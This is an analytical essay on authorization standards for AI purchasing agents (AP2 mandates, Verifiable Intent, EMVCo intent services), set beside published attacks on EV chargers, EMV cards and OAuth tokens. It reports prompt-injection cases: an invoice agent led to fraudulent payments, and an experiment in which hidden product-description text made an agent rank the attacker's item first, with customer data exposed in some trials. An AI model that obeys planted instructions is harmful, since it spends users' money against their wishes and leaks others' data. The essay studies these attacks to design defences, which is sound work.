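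Under the draft charter that Kühlewind (2026) circulated in May, extensions to HTTP, OAuth or token formats would carry the audit information. These extensions may not cover every step. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some services use browser cookies, API keys or home-made session tokens. An agent that signs in to an old website with a cookie breaks the audit trail unless something else links the two sides.

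Tracing also brings back the privacy problem of shared keys. If an agent uses the same trace identifier at every shop on an errand, the shops can match their records even if the agent uses a different key at each one.

### Reach and judgment

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't ensure that it chooses well. The buying agent could spend exactly €280 on two seats behind a pillar and still pass every check. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from confidential records. It can process them on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. Both produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Permission for one plan therefore doesn't automatically cover another, and completing the task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

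The usual argument for narrow permissions is that they limit the damage when an agent's judgment fails. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an invoice agent with broad access to a company's financial systems. An attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads, and the agent changes supplier records and starts fraudulent payments. If the agent could only propose payments to existing suppliers below a fixed amount, the same attack would do much less damage. The company could also estimate its maximum loss in advance, even though the agent's judgment would be no better.

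This reply is convincing for purchases, because money can be counted and a spending limit caps the loss. A user may reasonably decide that saving time is worth risking €280 on bad seats. Very tight limits also have drawbacks. An agent that must ask permission at every step saves little time, and a user who gets twenty requests a day may stop reading them.

The case for limits is weaker for information than for payments. An agent that can read a user's entire mailbox and send a single email can disclose all of it in that email, so limiting the number of messages hardly helps. The user could let one agent read the mailbox and another send messages, but Zhu and Wang show how two agents with such permissions can together do what neither could do alone. In their protocol, the checkpoint has to approve the complete operation under a single grant, including where the data comes from and where it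 is going. The software must therefore follow the data from one agent to the next, which is much harder than adding up payments.

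## Proving what the user asked for

An agent can present a genuine certificate and a valid token and still buy tickets for the wrong evening. The merchant sees an order from a known operator for an acceptable amount, so it has no reason to refuse. At least three things can lead to a purchase the user didn't want, and signatures help with some more than others:

| What went wrong | Example | What a signature can show |
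|---|---|---|
| An impostor posed as the user's agent | A fraudster's program orders tickets in the user's name | The impostor can't sign with the agent's key unless he has stolen it |
| The agent exceeded its authority | The user allowed €300 and the agent orders for €400 | The order contradicts the signed limit, provided someone compares the two |
| The agent misread the instruction, or someone manipulated the agent | The user wanted Saturday and the agent buys Friday | Nothing, unless the signed record includes the day |

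Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with impostors, and a payment token can block the €400 order. To deal with a purchase for the wrong evening as well, several companies are developing mandates, which are signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Google announced one of the main designs, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

### What the user and the merchant sign

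AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. AP2's 2026 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also requires a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user what they are about to sign. Ordinary software must run this screen without involving a language model.

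If the user is there to approve the order, the ticket purchase works like this:

1. The agent chooses two seats in row F. The merchant signs a record of the seats, the price and the terms, which commits it to supplying them.
2. The agent drafts both mandates, each with a hash of the merchant's signed order.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the order and the payment. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
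4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet provider, which checks it and releases a payment credential for this order.
5. The agent sends the credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant hashes its order again and compares the result with the hash in the mandate.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

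Both mandates contain H(*C*), the hash of the merchant's signed order *C*. Changing row F to row G would change the hash, so neither mandate would match the order any more. The wallet provider can therefore link the payment to one particular order without seeing the seats.

A hash alone might not keep the seats secret, because a concert has only a few thousand seats and a company could hash every possible order until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring a signature method that adds a random value to each signature. The signature is part of *C*, so nobody can guess the whole of *C*.

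### When the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example much like ours, in which a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. The user can't sign the order in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Version 0.2 added support for such purchases, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

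The user instead signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. Once the agent has found suitable tickets, it signs "closed" mandates with the final details. If our tickets go on sale on Friday at ten, while the user is at work, the mandates might contain the following:

| | Open mandates: the user signs on Thursday evening | Closed mandates: the agent signs on Friday at 10:02 |
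|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Either of two ticket shops | The first shop |
| Items | Two tickets, from a list of item numbers for the front block | Two tickets in row F |
| Amount | At most €300 | €280 |
| Agent's key | The public key | A signature from the matching private key |
| Expiry | Friday at noon | A few minutes later |
| Links | The payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout mandate | Both contain a hash of the merchant's order, and each contains a hash of its own open mandate |

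The merchant checks the shop and the items, and the wallet provider checks the amount and the payee. Neither needs to see the whole mandate. The list of shops consists of hashes, and the agent reveals only the entry it needs, so a shop doesn't learn that a rival was also on the list.

The wish to be close to the stage is harder to handle, because AP2's ready-made limits cover things like shops, item numbers, amounts, budgets and payment dates, but not the view from a seat. The agent has to translate the wish into a list of item numbers, which it can do only if the shop publishes them before the sale. Companies may define new kinds of limit, but AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a shop to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. The agent can then ask the user to approve the finished order directly.

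Even the simple limits can be misread. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples uses 100.50. A company that read 30,000 cents as euros would enforce a limit of €30,000 instead of €300.

The merchant also needs a reason to trust the signature on the open mandate. AP2 allows two methods. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a credential, and the user's device signs the mandate with it. In the other, the agent operator shows the mandate to the user and then signs it with the operator's own key. The second method is simpler, but the mandate proves only that the operator claims to have asked the user. The operator must also keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, or a manipulated agent could approve its own mandates.

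### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, works with AP2 and looks much like it. It builds up to three layers of signed credentials:

1. The user's bank or wallet provider signs a credential with the last digits of the card and the public key of the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs either a finished purchase, which is valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits together with the agent's key, which is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
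3. If the user has set limits, the agent signs the final purchase. One part goes to the card network and the other to the merchant, and both expire after about five minutes.

Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as coordinating the parties and Verifiable Intent as providing the evidence. Verifiable Intent's first layer seems the most useful addition in practice, because it lets a card network verify the user's key through the bank instead of relying on the agent operator's word.

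In one of Mastercard's examples, a user wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent that bought a child's racket from the right shop for $280 could pass the check. A ticket for the wrong day could also pass unless the list of permitted item numbers excluded it.

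Another objection, raised in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, is that these limits don't tie a purchase to the circumstances when the agent makes it. If a rail strike began overnight and the user could no longer reach the concert, Thursday's mandate would still be valid on Friday.

### Intent that lasts for months

Some instructions cover many purchases. A user might allow an agent to spend €100 a month on concerts at any of five shops. The mandate doesn't change as the agent spends, so it can't show how much of the €100 is left. AP2 has a budget limit for such cases, but someone has to add up the earlier payments.

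EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for this problem on 1 September. It proposes "Intent Services", which would let the companies involved in a payment register, look up and update what the user authorized before, during and after each purchase. EMVCo's examples are recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. EMVCo presents the services as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. In the concert example, a service could record that the agent had spent €70 at one shop, so a second shop's €50 order would fail.

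A service like this would serve the same purpose as the shared counter for sub-agents and have the same drawbacks. It would also store requests that never led to a purchase, so its operator would learn more about users than a counter's operator would.

Comments on EMVCo's framework closed on 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and mark the payments they make.

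### FIDO's two working groups

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two of its working groups would develop standards for agents. The new Agentic Authentication group is working on ways for users to delegate actions to agents without handing over their passwords. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The Payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. Google contributed AP2 to the Payments group, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent.

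FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as starting points that the members will evaluate and change. Merchants can use AP2 without waiting for the result. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common language for shops and agents, has an extension for it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how a shop declares its support in a public file. The extension takes effect only if the agent's platform supports it too.

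FIDO could also contribute by testing products. Shikiar, its chief executive, argues that standards need certification to show that products follow them. In Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, he says FIDO will look at whether digital wallets implement credential formats correctly. This matters for mandates because a wallet may display the order to the user.

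### Manipulating the agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested this on a shopping system they built to follow AP2's procedure for a user who is present. The system had one agent each for shopping, the merchant, the payment processor and the user's credentials, all running on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran ten trials per condition, always with the task of finding basketball shoes for outdoor use.

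In the first attack, a dishonest merchant's product description contained a hidden instruction telling the agent to favour that product. The agent ranked it first in all ten trials. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect was harder to separate from a normal recommendation. Without the attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

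In the second attack, a malicious user tried to talk the system into revealing other customers' data. The attack succeeded in two trials, and the system partly attempted to retrieve the data in three more.

| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | No irrelevant product ranked first |
| Instruction hidden in a product description | 10 | The attacker's product ranked first in 10, clearly against the user's wishes in 6 |
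| Request for another customer's data | 10 | Data exposed in 2, partial attempts in 3 |

The first result is strong evidence that the system was vulnerable, although a single task and model can't show how common the problem is. The 20% rate for the second attack is much less certain, because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

Debi and colleagues stress, correctly, that the mandates stayed cryptographically valid throughout. But the first experiment measured rankings, and the user still had to approve the order before paying, so a user who wanted another brand could have noticed. With open mandates, the user would not review the order before payment, and the only protection would be the limits they had already signed.

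The data leak seems to be mainly a fault in access control. A language model decided whose records to open, when ordinary software should have checked which customer had signed in. Version 0.2 of AP2, which came out after the experiment, requires ordinary software to do all validation.

### Using a mandate twice

A thief who copies a mandate, for example from a server's debugging logs, may not need to manipulate the agent. He could submit the mandate again at the same shop or try it at another. Even without a thief, an agent can submit a mandate twice to the same shop by resending an order when the shop is slow to reply.

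Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a study from eBay, tested two checks against this in a simulation. The first ties a mandate to its setting:

H(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The signed mandate contains a hash of the agent, merchant and request. When an order arrives, the verifier recomputes the hash from the actual agent, merchant and request, and rejects the order if the hashes differ. The second check uses a random number in each mandate that works only once. The verifier checks whether the number has been used and records it in a single step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

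| Checks in use | Same mandate again at the same shop | Mandate redirected to another shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Plus the setting | Accepted | Rejected |
| Plus the one-time number | Rejected | Accepted |
| Plus both | Rejected | Rejected |

The one-time number doesn't prevent redirection because the thief may use the mandate before its rightful owner does. The number is still unused at that point, so the verifier at the wrong shop accepts it.

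In a test with 5,000 requests, the verifier with both checks blocked every attack and rejected no valid orders. The version with only signatures and expiry dates blocked no attacks, but this was almost certain because Lan and colleagues had left out the checks that would have caught them. The timings and the comparison between the two checks are more informative. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds: 2.5 for the signature, 1.0 for the one-time number and 0.2 for the setting.

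The list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes, partly because the simulation lasted only ten seconds. The proposed design remembers each number for 60 seconds and rejects older mandates. If mandates were valid for a day, the same traffic would produce 864 million numbers, or roughly 100 gigabytes at the same size per entry. This is a good reason to apply the check to closed mandates, which can expire within minutes.

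Lan and colleagues tested AP2 before version 0.2. The newer text ties each payment to a particular checkout, but its protection against double spending is still rather weak. An agent with one open mandate could sign closed mandates for two shops at once, and each shop would see a valid order. Under AP2, the agent's software is supposed to wait for a receipt rejecting the first order before it signs another, and operators must protect these receipts from the language model. Wallet providers and networks are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. Requiring the wallet provider to reject them would be safer, because it sees both payments and isn't under the agent's control.

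### Does a signed mandate prove intent?

Whether a signed record matches what the user wanted depends on how the agent wrote it, how carefully the user read it and what the screen showed.

The agent usually writes the first draft of what the user approves. If a user asks for "good seats for the weekend", the agent may turn this into item numbers for Friday, Saturday and Sunday. AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding back to the user before it buys anything in the user's absence. This should catch many mistakes, but a user who didn't think about Friday may approve the list without noticing that Friday is on it.

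Many people still want to approve purchases themselves. Mastercard reports that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In June 2026, Mastercard, ING and Worldline announced what Oscilar, a risk-software company, called Europe's first end-to-end agentic payment in production. An assistant found concert tickets within a set budget but paid only after the user agreed.

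Approval works less well when people face many requests. Research on phones and web browsers gives some idea of how carefully people read such requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. In its online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

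Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about faulty certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. Users of both browsers clicked through less than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. People don't ignore every warning, and the design seems to make a large difference. A request to pay €280 may get more attention than a list of app permissions, at least if such requests are rare.

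Shikiar wants delegation that people can understand and control without constant intervention. Open mandates help, since one approval can cover a whole errand. But the user is then approving a range of outcomes, including some they might have rejected if they had seen them.

Reading the screen carefully doesn't protect users if it shows something different from what they are signing. In AP2's sample request, the agent sends the wallet the mandates in one object and the text for the screen, such as the merchant's name, the amount and a table of items, in another. If the wallet displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates, a manipulated agent could show the user two tickets for Saturday and obtain a signature for Friday.

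AP2's rules require the trusted surface to show the content of the mandate, so a wallet that showed something else would break them. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same danger in ordinary business payments, where two managers may approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file their company sends to the bank. They propose tying the approval to a hash of the exact transaction. But people can't read a hash, so the software that puts the transaction into words must still describe it accurately. The safest approach is for the wallet to ignore the agent's text and build the screen from the mandate itself.

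Defenders of mandates can accept most of these objections. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker and assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. They rely on the limits to cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. Kaushik defends mandates mainly as evidence of what the user approved, which banks, networks and merchants can all check without relying on one company's private logs.

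Both replies are reasonable, and a signed limit of €300 is much better than a chat log that only the operator can see. But a mandate is evidence of what the user approved, which can differ from what they intended. If the user asked for Saturday, the agent wrote Friday and the user signed without noticing, the mandate supports the merchant's claim that the order was valid and doesn't show that the agent made the mistake. The operator could keep the user's original words and store a hash of them in the mandate, so the user could later show what they had asked for. The merchant would see only the hash, and the user would need to reveal the words only in a dispute.

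## Valid credentials misused and weaker checks left open

Attackers can get past authorization checks without forging a signature. A relying party may still accept an older, weaker check, as when a merchant that takes signed mandates also accepts orders from anyone who types in the user's password. It may also accept a genuine credential in the wrong setting, for example if a token that an agent obtained for a ticket shop also works at a pharmacy. Researchers have found such weaknesses in car chargers and payment cards, and many early agents have them too.

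### Chargers without encryption

Since 2014, ISO 15118-2 has let chargers encrypt their connection to the car with TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. To find out how many do, Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic (2024), in *Current Affairs*, built a portable device that behaves like a car. It tries different combinations of protocol and encryption and disconnects before any power flows. They tested 325 public fast chargers from 26 manufacturers in the UK, Switzerland, Hungary and Croatia. The newest were installed in May 2024.

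| What the charger did | Share of chargers |
|---|---|
| Offered TLS when the car asked for it | 12% |
| Offered TLS in the form the standard requires | 6% |
| Accepted a car that asked for no encryption | All |
| Supported ISO 15118-2 | 47% |
| Supported its 2012 predecessor, DIN SPEC 70121, which has no encryption | All |
| Supported ISO 15118-20, which requires encryption | None |

Some of the chargers that offered TLS did so by accident. One manufacturer's devices all had the same certificate, which had expired in 2013, before the manufacturer built them. Another had shipped development software by mistake, and its chargers shared just two certificates, one of which had expired three months before the test. A third manufacturer's chargers broadcast the keys to their encrypted sessions because the production software mistakenly included a debugging feature.

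Hardware rarely prevents a charger from using TLS. Alpitronic, a large manufacturer, supplies many charging networks, but in this study only its chargers for Ionity used TLS. Operators decide whether to turn it on and have to obtain the certificates, and most seem to do this only when they want to offer Plug & Charge. Hubject's price was €3,900 per company and €0.99 per charger per year, which Szakály and colleagues consider affordable.

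In a newer German study, *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity*, Löw, Eder and colleagues (2026) combined field tests with data on more than 40,000 fast-charging points from December 2025. They assumed that an operator configures all its chargers from one manufacturer the same way, so one test could represent thousands of points. Checks at 16 stations supported this assumption. The results cover 51.9% of Germany's fast-charging points, and 27.4% of those offer TLS. So 14.2% of all points are known to offer TLS, and the rest either lack it or were not tested. The national share is probably below 27.4%, because the untested operators are mostly small and less likely to offer Plug & Charge.

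This isn't necessarily an improvement on the earlier 12%, because the countries and methods differ. One company, EnBW, can also change the German figure a lot, because it runs 18.5% of the country's charging points and none of its eight stations in the test used TLS. Löw and colleagues blame the cost and effort of certificates more than Szakály and colleagues do, and they suggest that chargers get certificates free and automatically, as websites can.

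Two devices that both support TLS may still connect without it. The car signals whether to use encryption before encryption begins, so that message is unprotected. *DCeption* (Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with radio equipment near the cable can interfere with this exchange so that the car and the charger each identify the other as an older model and connect without TLS. The attack worked from 1.5 metres away in the laboratory. The attacker could then change the charging messages. One car drew twice its requested current for 17 seconds before it shut down.

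A car that required TLS would be safe from this, but it couldn't charge at most of the stations in either survey. Szakály and colleagues propose a protocol extension that would let updated devices detect the interference and still work with old ones.

### One stolen certificate for every charger

Encryption is of limited use if the car can't verify which charger it is connected to. A web browser compares the name in a site's certificate with the address it requested. A charger's certificate also contains a unique identifier, but the car has no information about which charger its driver has parked at, so it has nothing to compare the identifier with.

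Szakály and colleagues identified a design flaw in the certificate system. A thief who extracts the certificate and private key from one charger can impersonate any charger, anywhere, to every car that trusts the same root, until the certificate expires or the car learns that the authority has withdrawn it. All the European Plug & Charge networks in the study used Hubject's root, so one theft could affect most of the market. A careful operator can't protect its customers, because the thief can steal the certificate and key from another operator's poorly secured charger.

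The study proposes two remedies. The first is to put the charger's location in its certificate, so that the car can compare that location with its own position from satellite navigation. A stolen certificate would then work only near the charger it came from. The authority would have to verify each charger's location, and in an underground car park the car might have to rely on its last known position.

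The second option is for the charger to send a recent statement, signed by the authority, that the charger's certificate is still valid. The car then doesn't need an internet connection, and the authority doesn't learn where the car is. ISO 15118-2 already requires such statements for the intermediate authorities in the chain, but not for the charger's own certificate, which is the easiest to steal. Even with this check, the statement can't expose a stolen certificate until someone has noticed the theft.

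Both remedies depend on cars rejecting chargers that don't comply. If a car still accepts certificates without a location, a thief can use an old one. The protection starts when the last of these certificates expires or cars stop accepting them.

### A payment signature that works at the wrong charger

The payment step of Plug & Charge has a similar gap. The car signs the charger's random number with its contract key, but the signature doesn't cover the charger's identity. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (Löw, Hutzelmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can connect a fake charger to a parked car and pass messages between the car and a real charger elsewhere. The parked car then signs the real charger's random number, and the car's owner pays for the attacker's electricity.

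The researchers demonstrated this with their own charger and a simulated victim's car. The fake charger also needs a certificate stolen from a real one, and Plug & Charge isn't yet common, so the immediate risk is small. Several manufacturers told the researchers they saw no immediate need to act. But chargers aren't always well protected. In 2024, a US government advisory warned that Alpitronic's fast chargers had shipped with default passwords for their administration panel, although nobody has publicly shown that an intruder could extract a certificate that way.

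The obvious fix is for the car to sign the charger's identifier together with the random number. The fake charger has to show the car the identifier in its stolen certificate, and the real charger checks the signature against its own identifier. The identifiers differ, so the payment fails.

Löw and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the present message format. The random number is 16 bytes long, and an updated charger would use five of them for its country and operator code. An old car signs all 16 bytes as before, while an updated car first compares the code with the charger's certificate. This version is weaker because the code identifies an operator, not a particular charger. Someone who stole a certificate from one charger could still use it for fraud at the same operator's other chargers.

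The updated car must also refuse to pay at chargers that haven't been updated, or the attacker will use one of those. The first drivers to get the fix would therefore lose Plug & Charge at many stations.

### How a failed check removed the PIN

In card payments, the terminal checks the card's signature and the issuer checks the cryptogram, but the two don't cover exactly the same data. *The EMV Standard* reported in 2020 that in most Visa contactless payments, neither check covered the message to the terminal indicating how the customer had proved their identity. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, placed two phones between their own card and the terminal and changed that message, so the terminal treated the customer as already verified by fingerprint or face scan. This let them pay about $190 in a staffed shop without a PIN. They recommended that terminals also verify the card's signature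 when a payment goes online, which requires new terminal software but no new cards.

In *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, the same researchers (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo) went on to bypass the PIN on Mastercard's cards by making the terminal treat them as Visa cards. The Hacker News' *Bypass MasterCard PIN* (2021) reports that they tested two Maestro debit cards and two Mastercard credit cards, all from different banks, and that one payment exceeded $400. Mastercard responded with countermeasures.

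*Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs* (Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo, 2023) showed that an attacker could remove the PIN requirement by making the certificate check fail. A card carries a list of the ways its holder can prove their identity, such as a PIN. The card's certificate protects this list, but the cryptogram that the issuer checks doesn't. When a terminal couldn't find the root key it needed, Mastercard's specification allowed it to carry on without the card's signature and leave the decision to the issuer. An attacker who caused this failure could therefore alter the list without the terminal or the issuer detecting the change.

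The researchers made 13 payments with eight of their own cards. Ten were above CHF 80, the local limit for paying without a PIN, and the researchers avoided the PIN in nine of those. The nine payments involved five cards from two banks, and the largest was for CHF 500. The terminal sometimes asked for a handwritten signature instead, which offers little protection when the cashier compares it with a signature shown on the attacker's own phone.

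Any of four parties could prevent this:

- The card could compare the terminal's account of how the customer was verified with its own list. This may not help if the card also allows a handwritten signature.
- The terminal could decline a payment when the certificate check fails.
- The issuer could decline it, since the terminal reports the failure.
- The card network could do the same for all its issuers.

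There are billions of cards but only thousands of issuers and a handful of networks, so a fix is quicker to introduce at the issuers than on the cards, and quicker still at the networks. EMV's specification already recommended a setting that would have made terminals decline the payments, but none of the terminals in the successful tests used it. Basin and colleagues suspect that manufacturers were afraid of turning away genuine customers. In the one failed attempt above the limit, the issuer's fraud system seems to have been triggered, and the terminal asked for the chip and the PIN. The researchers informed Mastercard in January 2022.

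The group has since formally verified kernel C8, a newer EMV contactless protocol, but the protocol protects only the payments that use it.

A ticket shop could easily make the same mistake with agents. Suppose it checks signed requests against the operator's key directory, but treats the agent as an ordinary visitor with full access if the directory doesn't respond. An attacker can then bypass the check by giving the address of a directory that doesn't exist. A failed check should leave the agent with fewer permissions than a successful one.

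### The magnetic stripe

Chip cards have had a magnetic stripe from the start. The stripe is weaker than the chip because it contains fixed data that anyone with a reader can copy, much like a bearer token. As US banks were introducing chip cards, *EMV: Why Payment Systems Fail* (Anderson and Murdoch, 2014) warned that fraud would take some time to fall because the cards would still have a stripe. Banks would go on accepting it because upgrading every cash machine and shop terminal would take many years.

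Some contactless cards imitated a magnetic stripe so they would work with older payment systems. In this mode, the terminal chose its random number from only 1,000 possibilities. *The EMV Standard* cites work from 2013 in which a phone held near a card collected the card's answers to all 1,000 numbers, which was enough to make a working copy. Many countries have since dropped the mode.

In 2021, Mastercard announced that it would phase out the magnetic stripe. Banks in most markets could leave it off new cards from 2024, and by 2033 no Mastercard credit or debit card is supposed to have one. The chip specifications date from the mid-1990s, so the two methods will have coexisted for nearly forty years.

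According to *The EMV Standard*, criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have stolen about €600,000 in 2010 and 2011 with another attack on EMV, which involved faking the card's reply to the PIN check.

### Passwords and long-lived keys

The user's password is the agent equivalent of the magnetic stripe. NIST reported in August 2026 that giving passwords to agents had quickly become common, both at home and at work. This is convenient because the agent can start at once and the shop doesn't have to support anything new. But the shop sees a normal customer login, so it can't apply a €300 limit or ask for a mandate.

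Developers take a similar shortcut with API keys, which may stay valid for months and often give broad access. NIST notes that developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Some developers also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agents can do nearly everything the developers can.

Agents may also ask for passwords themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, includes a function for asking the user for more information during a task. It's meant for questions such as which row of seats to book, but an agent could also use it to ask for login details. The protocol's documentation warns against using it for sensitive information.

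NIST says the secure method also has to be easy for consumers to use. That seems right, because a user who has to approve a token, register a device and set five limits will probably paste in the password instead.

### A theft of tokens in 2025

Replacing passwords with tokens still leaves a credential that thieves can steal. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft sales chatbot that the companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers dated the activity to 8–18 August and estimated that it may have affected more than 700 organisations.

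Salesloft later said that the intruder had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from an app that each customer had approved. The intruder also searched the copied records for credentials that people had pasted into support messages, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Each of those could have given access to another system without a token. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

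### Naming the recipient and proving the key

Audience restriction and proof of possession prevent different kinds of misuse of stolen tokens. With audience restriction, each token specifies which service it is for, and every other service must reject it. If a token for the ticket shop leaks, a pharmacy that trusts the same authorization server will refuse it. Proof of possession, as in DPoP, makes the token useless to a thief without the private key, even at the ticket shop.

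| Misuse | Audience restriction | Proof of possession |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest shop tries an agent's token at another shop | Stops it | Stops it, because the shop lacks the key |
| Thieves use Drift's tokens at Salesforce | No help, because the tokens were meant for Salesforce | Stops it if the thieves don't also get the key |
| A fake charger passes on a car's payment signature | Stops it if the signature also covers the charger's identity | No help, because the real car signs |
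| A planted instruction makes the agent place an order | No help | No help |

The Drift theft is a good argument for proof of possession, but only if the operator stores the keys separately from the tokens. An intruder in Drift's cloud systems might otherwise have found both together. A hardware security module would have stopped the intruder from taking the keys.

The charger attack shows why proof of possession isn't enough unless the proof names its recipient. The parked car proves it has its key, but the proof is valid at any charger. A DPoP proof contains the recipient's web address, so if a dishonest shop passed one on to another shop, the address wouldn't match the second shop's.

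NIST notes that both methods are available now, so operators needn't wait for a new agent standard. But the methods protect a shop only if it requires them. If its server also accepts bound tokens without a proof, to support older apps, a thief can use a stolen token by leaving out the proof.

### An end date for the old way

Suppose a shop accepts *n* kinds of credential, and *cᵢ* is what it costs an attacker to get past kind *i*. An attacker who can choose freely among them faces a cost of

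c = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Adding a stronger credential doesn't raise this minimum; the shop has to strengthen or withdraw the weakest one. The formula is slightly too pessimistic, because not every attacker can choose which option to attack. Optional TLS, for instance, still protects a charging session from someone who can listen but not transmit. But a thief with a stolen password usually can choose, and will use the weakest option.

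A new scheme needs a date on which the old one ends, and European charging rules show how that date can be left out. The Nationale Leitstelle data sheet *Technische Anforderungen an Betreiber von Ladeinfrastruktur gemäß AFIR* (2026) says that new public chargers in Germany have had to support ISO 15118-2 since 8 January 2026. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1804* (2025) requires public chargers installed or renovated from 1 January 2027 to support "at least" ISO 15118-20. This adds a protocol with compulsory encryption, but the annex sets no date for switching off the unencrypted ones.

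*Clarifying ISO 15118 Implementation under AFIR* (2026), from the industry association CharIN, asks the EU to postpone even the ISO 15118-20 requirement to January 2028. It also recommends that chargers keep falling back to older protocols, including the successor to DIN SPEC 70121. The delay is reasonable because the tests for the new standard's security features aren't finished and a related electrical standard isn't due before the end of 2027. The fallback is reasonable too, because millions of drivers can't replace their cars just because a protocol has expired, and being unable to charge would be worse for them than charging over an unencrypted connection.

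One compromise is to let old devices keep working with fewer functions. ISO 15118 already does this for payments by allowing Plug & Charge only over TLS. An old car can still charge, but its driver has to pay by card or app. This doesn't protect the charging messages, so the car must still limit the current on its own.

A ticket shop could treat agents the same way and move faster, since it can update its server overnight. It might let unsigned agents view seats but require a key-bound token for every order. It could announce six months ahead that it will stop accepting API keys, count the orders that still use them, and contact the operators of the agents placing those orders before the cutoff.

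Passwords are harder to retire because people still need to log in. The shop could require a passkey, which is a login key stored on the user's phone or computer, and a fresh fingerprint before each payment. An agent with only the password would then be unable to pay. But an agent working in the user's browser after the user has logged in could still fill the basket and request the fingerprint, and the purchase would look to the shop like any other customer buying two tickets.

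## Taking authority back

Revocation means withdrawing a credential or an authority before it expires. A user who sent an agent to buy two concert tickets may fall ill and want to cancel the purchase but keep using the agent for other errands. If an operator finds that an intruder has copied its agent's private key, it wants to stop everyone who uses the key.

| What someone withdraws | In the ticket example | What may carry on |
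|---|---|---|
| A key | The operator tells merchants to reject signatures from the copied key | Bearer tokens, which work without a key |
| A certificate | The authority withdraws the operator's certificate | The same key under a different certificate |
| A token | The authorization server cancels the €300 token | The agent's other tokens, and orders the shop has accepted |
| A delegation | The user ends the booking agent's permission | Sub-agents with tokens of their own |
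| An action under way | The agent asks the shop to cancel an order | Steps the shop has passed on, such as the card payment |
| A root | Merchants delete a root authority from their software | Sales at merchants that haven't updated |

Revocation can be too broad or too narrow. Withdrawing the operator's certificate because one user is ill would stop the agent for all its customers, while cancelling one token does little against an intruder who can request another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a token service that can revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens in a chain of delegation, or all tokens for one task, which is the level the ill user would need.

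### How a merchant finds out

Merchants can check a published revocation list or an online status service to learn whether an agent's certificate has been revoked. Alternatively, the agent can present a stapled status proof, which is a recent statement from the authority that the certificate is still valid. Szakály and colleagues proposed this remedy for chargers. The authority can also issue credentials that expire so soon that it can stop renewing them instead of revoking them.

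| Method | How long a withdrawn credential may still work | What the authority learns | If the status service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Until the merchant has the next list | That the merchant downloads lists | The merchant can use its last list until that gets too old |
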